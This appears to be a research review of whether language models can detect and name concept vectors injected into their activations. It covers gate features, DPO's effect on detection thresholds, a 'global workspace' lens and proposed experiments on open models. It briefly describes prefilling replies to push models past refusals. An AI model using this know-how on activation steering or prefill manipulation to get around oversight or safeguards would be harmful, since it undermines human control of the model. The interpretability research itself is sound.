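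Comparisons between models give mixed evidence for a general monitor. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best on all three tasks, which could reflect a shared mechanism or just greater capability. The order was different when Lindsey tested control over internal states. He told each model to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured how closely its activations matched the vector for that word. All the Claude models had a stronger match when told to think about the word, but the difference was typically larger in the older, less capable ones. This is only weak evidence against a general monitor because, as Lindsey notes, the task may not require introspection.

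A monitor that could answer arbitrary questions should also work when the question doesn't mention injections. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. In one of them, after "amphitheaters" was injected, the model described architectural spaces in its processing. Perhaps the model has to be told what to look for, but the result provides no evidence of a representation that the model can use to answer any question.

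### Noticing an injection and naming it

Even the injected-thought test seems to involve at least two mechanisms. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B detects injections best when they enter in the middle layers, but its ability to name the concept after a supplied "yes" keeps improving as the injection moves toward the late layers. The concepts it detects most often are also the ones it names most often, but only for injections in the middle-to-late layers. Macar and colleagues infer that the mechanisms are mostly separate and may overlap in some layers. Their interventions support this inference, since resetting the gate features harms detection much more than naming.

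The larger models that Lederman and Mahowald tested gave less uniform results. Qwen3-235B reported injections most often at layer 30 but named the right concept most often at layer 70 (13.9%). In Llama 3.1 405B, both rates peaked at layer 30, at 31.7% for reporting an injection and 12.9% for naming the right concept. Either the separation by layer is not universal, or the Llama test, which sampled only every tenth layer, was too coarse to show it.

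Lederman and Mahowald argue that these models detect that something happened but not what it was. On their account, the model names the concept correctly when the injection makes it talk about that concept, as injections usually do, and a wrong name is a default guess. Qwen's usual wrong guess, "apple", was also Llama's most common one, at 21.3%. Qwen does favor "apple" in general, giving it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", though only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". But under the injected-thought prompt without an injection, the probability of "apple" was at most 0.014% at any layer, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the guesses. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.

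The timing of the guesses fits this account. Qwen's wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model gives a default guess unless the continuing injection has had time to push it toward the right word. They also found that the "yes" or "no" was usually clear before any concept appeared, but this is less informative because the prompt asks for the answers in that order.

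Another experiment replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the name of the concept about to be injected, such as "Bread." This improved naming more than detection at every layer compared. In Qwen, the largest gain was 17.7 percentage points in correct naming and 11.4 in detection. In Llama, the gains were 9.3 and 7.8. The model could have copied the name from the visible text, so the gain in naming is weak evidence of how it normally identifies an injection. The experiment does show that information that helps the model name a concept may help much less with detection.

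The control trials also bear on the prefill experiment, because neither model ever reported an injection when the odd word was in the text without a vector. A single alarm that responded to anything out of place should have responded to "Bread." as a reply to an explanation of the experiment. The result rules out only the crudest kind of general alarm, since a more refined monitor could still distinguish a misplaced word from an injected thought.

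Gemma reports some injected concepts nearly always and others never, so its detector is clearly sensitive to the direction of the vector. Detection can still be blind to content in the traced circuit, because different evidence carriers lower the same gate features, so a gate's activation doesn't indicate which concept the experimenter injected.

### Training on one task

If detection and naming depended on one monitor, improving that monitor for detection should also improve naming. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They trained two versions of the model by adding a small set of adjustable weights. One version learned only to say whether there was an injection, while the other also learned to name the concept.

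The task was designed to be hard to solve by steering alone. The vectors had a strength of 1 and were added at layer 42, only at the prompt tokens, so nothing pushed the model toward the concept while it wrote its answer. The required answer format also varied between prompts. One prompt told the model to reply "east" for an injection and "west" for none, which kept it from learning a fixed link between an injection and the word "yes". The test used 50 nouns absent from training.

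| | Injections reported | False positives | Injected concept named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, told to answer briefly | 37.2% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Trained on detection only | 100% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Trained on detection and naming | 100% | 0% | 84.6% |

A model that detected injected activations perfectly gained almost no ability to name the injected concept. The information needed to name it was available, since the version trained on naming could use it. Thompson and colleagues conclude that detection and naming may depend on separate mechanisms.

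Neither kind of training significantly improved control over internal states in a test similar to Lindsey's. The model trained only on detection did slightly better than the untrained model (p = 0.12), and the one trained on naming did slightly worse (p = 0.06). With 50 test concepts, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. The task also requires the model to change its activations, which it might be unable to do even if it can monitor them.

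Asking the model questions about the injected concept tests more directly for a general representation. Thompson and colleagues asked whether the concept was a living thing, where one might find it, and what its opposite was, and told the model not to name the concept. They tried six concepts per question. For the first question, the untrained and detection-only versions answered "living" every time, even for concrete and spears. The version trained on naming did the same, except that it answered "Popes" when the concept was popes. When asked for the opposite of "champions", it answered "champions". It seems to have learned to produce the name rather than to reason about the concept. But the sample is tiny, and Thompson and colleagues didn't test a larger one because the trained versions did not seem to do better than the untrained model.

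These results are better evidence of what training added than of what the model had before. Training a model to give one of two answers does not reward it for building a representation that also supports naming. Training may reduce errors fastest by adding a new shortcut, even if the original model has a more general mechanism. The test prompts also overlapped with the training prompts, so the 100% result shows that detection generalizes to new concepts but not that it generalizes to new ways of asking.

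Transfer might be better between more similar tasks. For example, comparing the strengths of two injections requires information about the injections but doesn't require naming a concept. Gemma 4 models did this well in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. Training a model on detection and then testing it on strength comparison would show whether the two tasks share a signal for the size of a disturbance.

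### A shared set of concepts that models can put into words

The best evidence for a general representation comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026). They found a set of directions in Claude models that many different computations can use. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes.

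To find the directions, they developed the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each entry of the residual stream in the final layer would change if an entry in an earlier layer changed slightly. The researchers computed these tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them over the texts, the positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

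There is one such J for each layer. Multiplying an activation h by J estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's own output matrix U then converts the result into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging matters because a direction might raise the logit of "bread" in one text by accident, but a direction that raises it across many texts, either immediately or later in the text, represents something the model is disposed to say in a suitable context.

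Each token has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. Typically, about 25 of these vectors are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they carry persistent, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

The model uses these vectors for more than producing words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" active in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" component of the activations for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76 cases, or in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. A single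 representation can therefore provide input to many circuits, though not reliably for every kind of concept.

The layers where Opus 4.1 does best on the prefill and injected-thought tasks are both within the range that Gurnee and colleagues found in Sonnet 4.5. If Opus 4.1 has a similar range, the two tasks could draw on the same set of concepts at different depths. This possibility weakens the case that different best layers imply separate representations.

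### Naming again, rather than noticing

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes a version of the injected-thought test, but it measures only whether the model names the injected concept. The researchers write the start of the model's answer, including the claim that it has detected an injected thought, and the model supplies the concept. Without an injection, its most likely word is "elephant". When the researchers add the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's turn, it answers "lightning". The score depends on how highly the injected concept ranks among the possible next words, so a high score can't show that the model noticed the injection.

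In tests of naming, the researchers took concept vectors made by Lindsey's method and split each into a part that a few J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Scaled to the same size, it led the model to name the concept nearly as often as a pure J-lens vector did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. When the researchers kept the remainder from reactivating the relevant J-lens vectors in later layers, its effect nearly vanished.

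Some attention heads carry J-lens vectors between tokens. Setting the output of the top 1% of these heads to zero lowered the rate at which the model named injected concepts from 0.54 to 0.09. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Removing the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, so the effect was fairly specific. It also made the model's descriptions of its own experience somewhat less experiential, so at least two kinds of self-report depend on these heads. But the heads seem to carry concepts in general, and a head can carry "lightning" to the answer without representing that the concept is out of place.

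One experiment, however, hints that detecting a mismatch may not depend on the representations the model uses to name what it has read. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage containing a French sentence and replaced "Spanish" with "French" among the active J-lens vectors. The model then said French when asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, but it still answered correctly that the passage with the French sentence switched languages. The analogy with injections is limited because the mismatch was in the text. The researchers also made the replacement only on the tokens of the question, so the model could already have detected the switch while reading the passage.

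The method selects directions for their average effect on the words a model produces, so it is unsurprising that those directions control what the model says about an injected concept. The comparison with the remainder of each concept vector and the tests of silent reasoning make the finding more than a consequence of how the directions were selected. However, the lens might miss a signal that mainly made "yes" more likely on this one question, because its average effect over 1,000 ordinary texts could be small.

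The lens also gives an unordered list of words, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active but not how the model relates them. Similarly, a model could represent "bread" and "thought" without representing that it is having a thought about bread. A general monitor in Lindsey's sense would need to represent that relation. The J-lens vectors could instead be a common store that several narrow circuits read from, including a separate one for detecting injections.

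Some of the words the lens finds look like comments on the model's own processing. In one experiment, researchers wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's answer for it, choosing an option the model had earlier rejected. The lens then showed "BUT" much more strongly than when the supplied choice matched the model's preference. The model still defended the supplied choice in 88% of cases, so this signal, whatever it represents, rarely changed the answer.

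In another experiment, they told the model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway, as did words beginning with "fail" (on 93% of trials) and "damn" (on 82%). Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept, and both were much rarer in the base model. They could represent having failed to suppress a thought, the kind of self-monitoring that a general account needs. But an instruction not to think about something might activate the idea of failure whether or not the model fails. The model hardly ever suppressed the concept, so there were too few successful trials to tell the two explanations apart.

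## How training produces the circuit

Ordinary training contains no injections, so a circuit that responds to them must have developed for another use or as a by-product. The closest thing in training is dropout, which some developers use to make models more robust, but many recent models are trained without it. Fornasiere and colleagues found that the eight models they tested can locate both dropout and noise, though the models' documentation indicates that their training included neither.

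### What the circuit might be for

One candidate is a circuit that tracks how likely the text is, which helps a model predict what comes next. Two results count against it. Fornasiere and colleagues found that most models do not assign disturbed sentences a lower probability, and G. and Lindsey found that signals of surprise did not drive Llama's judgments about prefilled answers. But neither test used the injected-thought question. A "bread" vector makes words about bread more probable to a model, so the ordinary words of the prompt could become less probable, and a circuit that tracks likelihood might respond.

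Detecting words that someone else wrote into a reply has a more obvious use than detecting injected activations. People prefill replies in this way to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic trains Claude to resist this. The prefill experiment is also the best evidence that a model uses its earlier internal states for an ordinary purpose. But the injections that change Claude's judgment of a prefilled word work best at a different layer from those it reports as thoughts, so training against prefills may have produced the ability to detect prefills without the ability to report injected thoughts.

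Assistant training also teaches many models to deny that they have thoughts or feelings. This could explain why they answer "no" by default, and weakening a model's learned tendency to refuse does raise its detection rate. The gate features can't serve only to deny inner states, though, because they are also active before the "no" in phrases such as "look no further".

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues suggest that the direction separating the concepts Gemma 3 27B reports from those it misses may help the model recognize factual content, which would stand out in a conversation about an AI's mind. Activations from ordinary prompts about code, science and concrete objects lay further along this direction than those from prompts involving abstract concepts, self-corrections or questions about the model's identity. In a sample of pretraining text, scientific abstracts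 and legal documents lay further along it than hedged or opinionated writing. The proposed role has some support, but the direction explains only about a third of the variation in detection between concepts.

### Base models and assistants

The base Claude models that Lindsey tested generally made many false reports, and none did better on injection trials than on controls. The Gemma 3 27B base model also outputs "yes" about equally often with and without an injection. Macar and colleagues took its concept vectors from the base model, so the failure isn't caused by using vectors from another version of the model.

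The base model's internals differ too. In the assistant version, the layer 45 MLP has the largest effect on detection, but resetting or patching any single component of the base model made no meaningful difference. In the base model, the gate feature L45 F9959 still shows an inverted V as injection strength varies, but a much weaker one, and L50 F167 shows none. Macar and colleagues infer that later training develops the gates rather than just bringing out gates that already work. One weakness of the comparison is that they measured both versions with transcoders trained on the assistant, which may describe the base model's MLPs less accurately.

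OLMo 3.1 32B allows a finer comparison because its developers released the model after each stage of training. The stages are, in order, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (in which the model learns to imitate example answers), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The base model and the fine-tuned version both make many false reports. After DPO, the model makes almost no false reports but still reports a moderate share of injections.

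DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. It adjusts the weights to widen the margin

[log p(better) − log p₀(better)] − [log p(worse) − log p₀(worse)]

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage.

To find out which part of this matters, Macar and colleagues further trained the fine-tuned version of OLMo on 5,000 pairs in several ways. They scored each resulting model by its detection rate minus its false positive rate, so a model that gives the same answer on every trial scores zero.

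| Further training | Score in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| Another method that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with randomly assigned labels | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating the worse answers | −16.2 |

Training on good examples alone does not produce the ability to detect injections, since imitating the better answers slightly lowered the score. The model needs to contrast them with worse answers, and the labels have to be correct. A model could achieve part of the gain from DPO, the rise from −11.5 to zero, by always answering "no". To score above zero, it has to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

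The negative scores are odd, since they mean the model reports an injection less often when there is one than when there isn't. Grading may contribute, because the judge counted incoherent answers as non-detections, and a strong injection can make an answer incoherent. In a model that often answers "yes" even without an injection, this would lower the rate of reported injections on injection trials only.

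The subject of the pairs matters surprisingly little. Training on any one of the eight domains in the data gave a positive score, from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual text. Training on any seven of them gave at least +8.3. The safety data was the least effective on its own, although it is presumably the most likely to contain lessons about an AI's inner states. So OLMo probably didn't learn the ability from examples of what an AI should say about itself.

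DPO improves Gemma's score much less. In the best run on its base model, the score rose from −2.7 to +4.6, while Google's own assistant version scores +38.2. Google's training must include something these runs lacked. Macar and colleagues say they have not identified how post-training causes the change in either model.

### Locating injections before assistant training

In November 2026, Rubin and colleagues reported results that seem to conflict with this account. An OLMo 3 32B base model, which had no assistant training, located the injected sentence on 89.6% of trials.

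Information about the injection's location appears much earlier in training than correct answers do. After 8.4 billion tokens, well under 1% of the total, a linear classifier identified the injected sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers on the same trials were still at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the classifier's accuracy was 99.1%, and the model's was almost as high.

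The comparison favors the classifier because it learned from 288 labeled trials, while the model saw no examples. Still, the classifier's score shows that the location is available early and in a simple form at the position where the model answers.

Untrained networks also carry some information about which sentence received an injection, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Rubin and colleagues gave three networks with random weights a numbered list of sentences, with no instructions or question, and injected a random vector into one sentence. At the highest strength, a classifier reading a token just after the list picked the right sentence on 31.5% of trials. After 256 more tokens, accuracy was 21.5%, compared with about 11% without an injection. The information disappeared completely when the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the injected sentence in layers above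 the injection. The accuracy of a classifier trained on numbered sentences also fell to about chance when the numbers were removed, although removing them shortened the text as well.

The model therefore needs training to answer correctly, even though the trace appears in later columns without it. Fornasiere and colleagues found a similar delay with dropout and noise. OLMo 3.1 32B was near chance at identifying the disturbed sentence for most of pretraining and improved only in the last checkpoints. It could identify which of two sentences was about animals much earlier, so the question format does not explain the delay.

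Localization can appear early and yes-or-no detection late because only a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold for how strong a trace must be to count. The injections also differ, since Rubin and colleagues injected vectors four times as long as a typical activation at layer 0, while Macar and colleagues injected concept vectors at layer 25. But the difference in question can create the gap by itself. With the same kinds of disturbance, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model is almost perfect at identifying which of two sentences was disturbed, but performs at chance when asked whether there was a disturbance at all.

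### Raising the threshold

Fornasiere and colleagues followed these yes-or-no answers through the later stages of OLMo's training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger, so its answers distinguished the cases one stage earlier for dropout and noise than for concept vectors. DPO then made "yes" answers less common. This effect was even larger on questions with no right answer, but it was absent on questions where "yes" was correct.

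The researchers describe this using signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can distinguish two cases from how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes". DPO raised this evidence threshold without reducing the model's ability to distinguish the cases. It also raised the threshold for uncertain questions in general, which is further evidence that the default "no" is not specifically a denial of inner states.

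A higher threshold might also explain part of the change in how OLMo and Gemma respond to concept vectors. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever some internal signal exceeds a threshold, and the signal follows a bell curve on both clean and injected runs. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean runs. Injections raise it for some concepts and lower it for others, so on injected runs it has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 3.

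| Threshold | "Yes" on clean runs | "Yes" on injected runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 13% |

At the lower threshold, the model appears to detect nothing, much like the Gemma base model. At the higher threshold, it reports some injections with almost no false alarms, though the signal is the same. Equal rates of "yes" in a base model therefore don't prove that it lacks a usable signal. In Gemma, however, the weaker inverted V and the missing effect of layer 45 suggest that training changes more than the threshold.

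### A fixed vector that raises detection

Macar and colleagues also tested whether training a single bias vector could improve detection in the assistant version of Gemma 3 27B. They added the vector to the output of one MLP layer on every run, with or without an injection. They trained it on 8,000 examples with 400 concepts and kept the model's own weights fixed. On 100 other concepts, the best vector, at layer 29, raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points. The share of trials on which the model also named the right concept rose by 54.7 points, and there were still no false positives.

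The vector is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether there is an injection. The existing network has to detect that. The toy circuit of carriers and gates shows how a constant can still help. There, the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit was −5 without an injection, −1 with a weak one and +3 with a strong one. Adding 2 to each difference gives −3, +1 and +5, so the model also reports the weak injection and still answers "no" when there is none.

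The real vector probably does something similar, since the logit lens shows a "YES" component in it at layers 33 to 36. But for all 28 concepts tested, it also lowers the activity of gate L45 F9959 and sends more of the injection's effect through features in layers 58 to 61. It improves detection of injections above layer 29 as well. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly brings out an ability the model already had and makes its reports more assertive.

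The improvement doesn't extend to other kinds of self-report. With the vector, Gemma recognized only 16.1% of prefilled answers as prefilled, down from 36.3% without it. When a hint changed its answer to a difficult science question, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 19.4% of the time, down from 44.6%. Its answers in both tests were also about half as long. The drop in prefill detection is consistent with Gemma using a different mechanism for that task, but a more assertive model may also be more likely to claim any text as its own.

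### Training a model to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven assistant models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report and name injected concepts. They added each concept's vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the network, and used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. After training, Qwen2.5-32B had the highest detection rate at 95.5%, up from 7.9%, while Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none in this test.

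To find out what such a detector responds to, Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested their trained Gemma 2 9B on vectors made by other methods. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| How the researchers made the vector | Similarity to the training method's vector | Detection |
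| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between cluster centers | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

They conclude that the model learned to detect certain directions, not anomalies in general. But this result is partly due to their training data, because one in every eight detection examples used a random vector and gave "no injection" as the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a detector this narrow, without establishing that it always does.

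Fonseca Rivera and Africa also traced what happens to an injected vector on its way up the trained Gemma. At each layer, they subtracted the activations of the clean run from those of the injected run. Just after the injection at layer 28, these differences point in diverse directions. They then turn gradually toward a shared direction, and their average similarity to it rises from about 0.2 to about 0.75 by layer 41, the last one. The final difference is fairly predictable from the injected vector v by a formula of the form

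Av + b

with the same matrix A and constant vector b for every concept. When the researchers skipped the layers in between and added the predicted difference directly at layer 41, the model's probability of reporting a detection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after a normal injection. Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326, slightly less than the 0.348 without any injection.

This shows that the shared direction is enough to produce the report, but it is weaker evidence about how the model detects anything, because layer 41 comes immediately before the output, where any successful detector has to lead to similar words whatever the concept. For "anger", the predicted difference strongly favors "Yes" and "detect" over "No". The gradual turn is more informative because it shows that the decision doesn't happen in a single layer. Removing the five most influential attention heads in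 any one layer also hardly changed detection, but it fell almost to its clean level when the researchers kept all attention outputs from layer 29 upward at their clean values.

The model uses this signal for little besides the report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favored a particular wrong answer to a factual question. In principle, a model that detected the injection could resist it. All five trained models they tested instead gave the wrong answer more often than the original models did, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This is partly because strong injections often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent. Even so, there is no sign that detecting an injection helps a model correct for it.

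### An existing mechanism or a new one

The fixed vector is the best evidence that training can reveal a mechanism the model already has, since it leaves all the weights unchanged and still works for new concepts. It doesn't show where that mechanism came from, because the vector was added to a model that had already completed its assistant training.

Fine-tuning on injections is more likely to add something new. A formula of the same form predicts how a vector changes as it passes through the layers of Gemma 2 9B almost as well before fine-tuning as after (a similarity of 0.79 compared with 0.83). But the differences it predicts for the original model don't trigger reports in the trained one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training redirects an existing process toward a new output. That process may just be the normal handling of concepts, so it doesn't show that the original model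 was already detecting injections. Thompson and colleagues found that a model trained only to detect injections still can't name them, which also suggests that fine-tuning adds something narrow.

DPO changes the weights, but its data contains no injections, so it can't reward a model for detecting them. It can only teach things that help the model choose better answers in general, which could include a stricter standard for saying "yes". Such a standard produces accurate reports only if something in the network already varies with the injection. The work on OLMo shows that pretraining provides such a signal for noise, dropout and the location of a vector. No one has yet shown that the base model has one for the injected-thought question.

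## Experiments on open models that would separate the hypotheses

Most of these studies tested one model on one task, so the three hypotheses have rarely been tested in the same experiment. Open models make such experiments possible because anyone can read and change their activations. But attribution graphs, the standard tool for tracing a computation step by step, leave out the step on which the hypotheses differ most.

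### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph maps the steps by which a model arrives at a particular next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Circuit Tracing*, using a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features. On a varied set of texts, their best replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original only half the time.

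For each prompt they study, they therefore add an error term to each layer, equal to the exact difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only for that prompt, because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the error terms are specific to the input. A clean run and an injected run therefore need separate graphs, even though the text is the same.

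With attention and normalization frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The input to a feature t is then a sum over earlier features s:

input to t = Σ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the fixed sum over all direct paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Each product aₛwₛₜ is an edge of the graph. Edges also come from the prompt's tokens and the error terms, and the graph ends at the logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so pruning keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behavior that the graph explains by 20%.

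Error terms are a problem for studying injections because they have no incoming edges, so the graph can't trace influence that passes through them back to its source. They are largest on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a harmful request in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms. An injected vector several times its normal size is also far from anything in the transcoder's training data, so it may produce large error terms too.

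Second, a graph contains only active features and does not show why a feature is less active than it might have been. The gate feature L45 F9959 in Gemma 3 27B keeps roughly half of its activation under injection. In a graph of the injected run, it would appear as a feature that promotes "No", with no sign that the injection had weakened it. Ameisen and colleagues deal with suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts. Macar and colleagues' steering attribution makes a similar comparison across injection strengths and also lets the attention weights change.

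### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The attribution graph correctly traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B. The model chose by attending to that option over the others, and the graph treats attention as fixed.

Zou and colleagues' router heads would produce the same failure. The injection draws their attention to a token, and they take the position from the value stored there, which can be ordinary. A graph of the injected run could therefore trace the answer "6" to ordinary information about position 6, with no edge from the injection. If detection works by reading stored states, a standard graph can miss the detection and show only the information read afterward.

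Query-key attribution fills much of this gap. Kamath and colleagues used it to trace the attention of concordance heads to pairs of features, and they also computed how much each head contributes to each edge. For the question about the war, they found that the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and tested this by steering those features from one option to another. Applied to gate heads, the method could show whether the relevant feature in the injected column represents bread or something more general, such as a word that doesn't belong.

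It is also limited because a score for one token does not determine the attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the tokens. Another limit is that heads compensate for each other. To change Haiku's answer in a task that involved repeating a name, Kamath and colleagues had to steer 3% to 10% of the heads, but they needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest.

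In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components. Using their method to contrast keys from clean and injected runs might show whether gate heads respond to one component that many concepts share or to a different one for each concept.

### What each hypothesis predicts

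The table lists the predictions for seven interventions. The hypothesis of several narrow circuits is compatible with either of the others, so its column gives the expected result when researchers repeat the intervention on other tasks.

| Intervention | Comparison with context | Reading stored states | Several narrow circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the same vector where the context makes the concept expected and where it does not | Equally many reports, or fewer where the concept is expected | More reports where it is expected if heads only carry the concept, fewer if they check it against the topic | Context matters on some tasks only |
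| Inject only at earlier tokens | Few reports, unless the comparison takes place at those tokens | Reports continue | Reports continue on some tasks only |
| Block attention from the answering token to the injected ones | Little change if the answering column also has the vector | Reports fall to the false positive rate | Reports fall on some tasks only |
| Restore gate features to their clean values | Reports fall | Reports fall only if the heads act through these features | Reports of injected thoughts fall, but judgments of prefilled words do not |
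| Patch gate heads | Little change if the answering column has the vector | Clean outputs suppress reports and injected outputs produce them | Reports of a position change, but other self-reports do not |
| Reuse the components from one task in another | No prediction | No prediction | Little effect on the other task, whereas a general monitor predicts a large one |
| Replace the injection with a matched prompt | Few reports, because the prompt makes the activations expected | Similar reports if the prompt leaves similar keys and values | Prompts and injections can act through different components |

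Researchers have already run three of these experiments. Macar and colleagues restored the gate features in Gemma 3 27B, and Zou and colleagues patched gate heads in three smaller models. Zou and colleagues also injected only at earlier tokens, as did Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. But no published study appears to have combined all three experiments in one model, which would be necessary to learn whether the gate heads act through the gate features.

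The other experiments have been done only in part or not at all. Fonseca Rivera and Africa held attention at its clean values, but in a model they had trained to detect injections. Rubin and colleagues blocked attention to an injected sentence, but in networks with random weights. Nobody seems to have tried either intervention on the injected-thought question in an ordinary assistant model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel ran the matched prompt on four open models but measured only the answers. Zou and colleagues reused their heads with new sets of labels, but always on the same task. They list free-form reports as a next step.

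Lederman and Mahowald ran the experiment closest to the context test. They put the concept's name into the conversation before injecting the concept, and detection rose. If the model detected injections by comparing them with the context, we would expect detection to fall. However, a one-word reply of "Bread." to a researcher's explanation does little to make bread an expected topic.

### Two designs that need care

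In the context test, adding the same vector everywhere is a weaker test than it seems. In the earlier example with invented numbers, where the "bread" activation is normally 8 in a recipe and 0 in a tax form, adding 4 gives the same deviation in both texts, so a detector that simply subtracts the expected value should respond equally. It would respond less in the recipe only if it also allowed for bread varying more there. Setting the activation to a fixed level separates the accounts better:

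| Intervention | Recipe: total | Recipe: deviation | Tax form: total | Tax form: deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Set to 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

A detector with a fixed threshold responds to the total level. It would produce more reports in the recipe than elsewhere when the experimenter adds 4, and equally many when the experimenter sets the level to 12. A detector that subtracts the expected level would produce equally many reports when the experimenter adds 4, and fewer in the recipe when the experimenter sets the level to 12. The experiment also needs recipes without an injection, to measure false alarms.

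Blocking attention to the injected tokens has a different problem. In Lindsey's test, those tokens include the question, so a model that can't attend to them can't read what it has been asked. It is better to leave attention in place and replace the keys and values at those tokens with the ones from a clean run. When the model answers, it then reads the same text, with no trace of the vector in those keys and values. This amounts to injecting only from the answering token onward, which is the reverse of injecting only at earlier tokens, and one experiment can include both conditions.

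### A worked experiment

The usual injection adds the vector to Gemma 3 27B both at the token position where it answers and at earlier tokens. The experiment tests which of these the model's reports depend on, and whether the layer 45 MLP matters equally in both cases. That MLP is a good target because resetting it lowers detection from about 39% to 24% under the usual injection, and the reset doesn't require a transcoder.

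This experiment keeps the prompt, the 500 concepts, the injection layer (37) and the strength (4) that Macar and colleagues used. It adds the concept vector to the earlier tokens, to the answering column (the last prompt token and the answer tokens), to both, or to neither. In each case, the layer 45 MLP's output is left intact, replaced with its average over clean runs, or altered by adding a random vector with the same norm as the change the replacement makes. With one answer per concept for each of trial numbers 1 to 10, these 12 conditions give 60,000 answers. Macar and colleagues collected 50,000 to measure their basic detection rates.

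**Sham trials.** The trials with no vector follow a design by Ferrara, who paired each intervention with a sham run on the same item. Ferrara combines the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F in a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A model that always says "yes" scores zero. For Gemma, however, d′ is awkward, since it is infinite when there are no false alarms. A common correction counts half a false alarm instead. A detection rate of 39% then gives a d′ of 3.4 with 5,000 sham trials but 2.8 with 500, though the model behaves identically. The detection rate minus the false positive rate is a safer main measure here.

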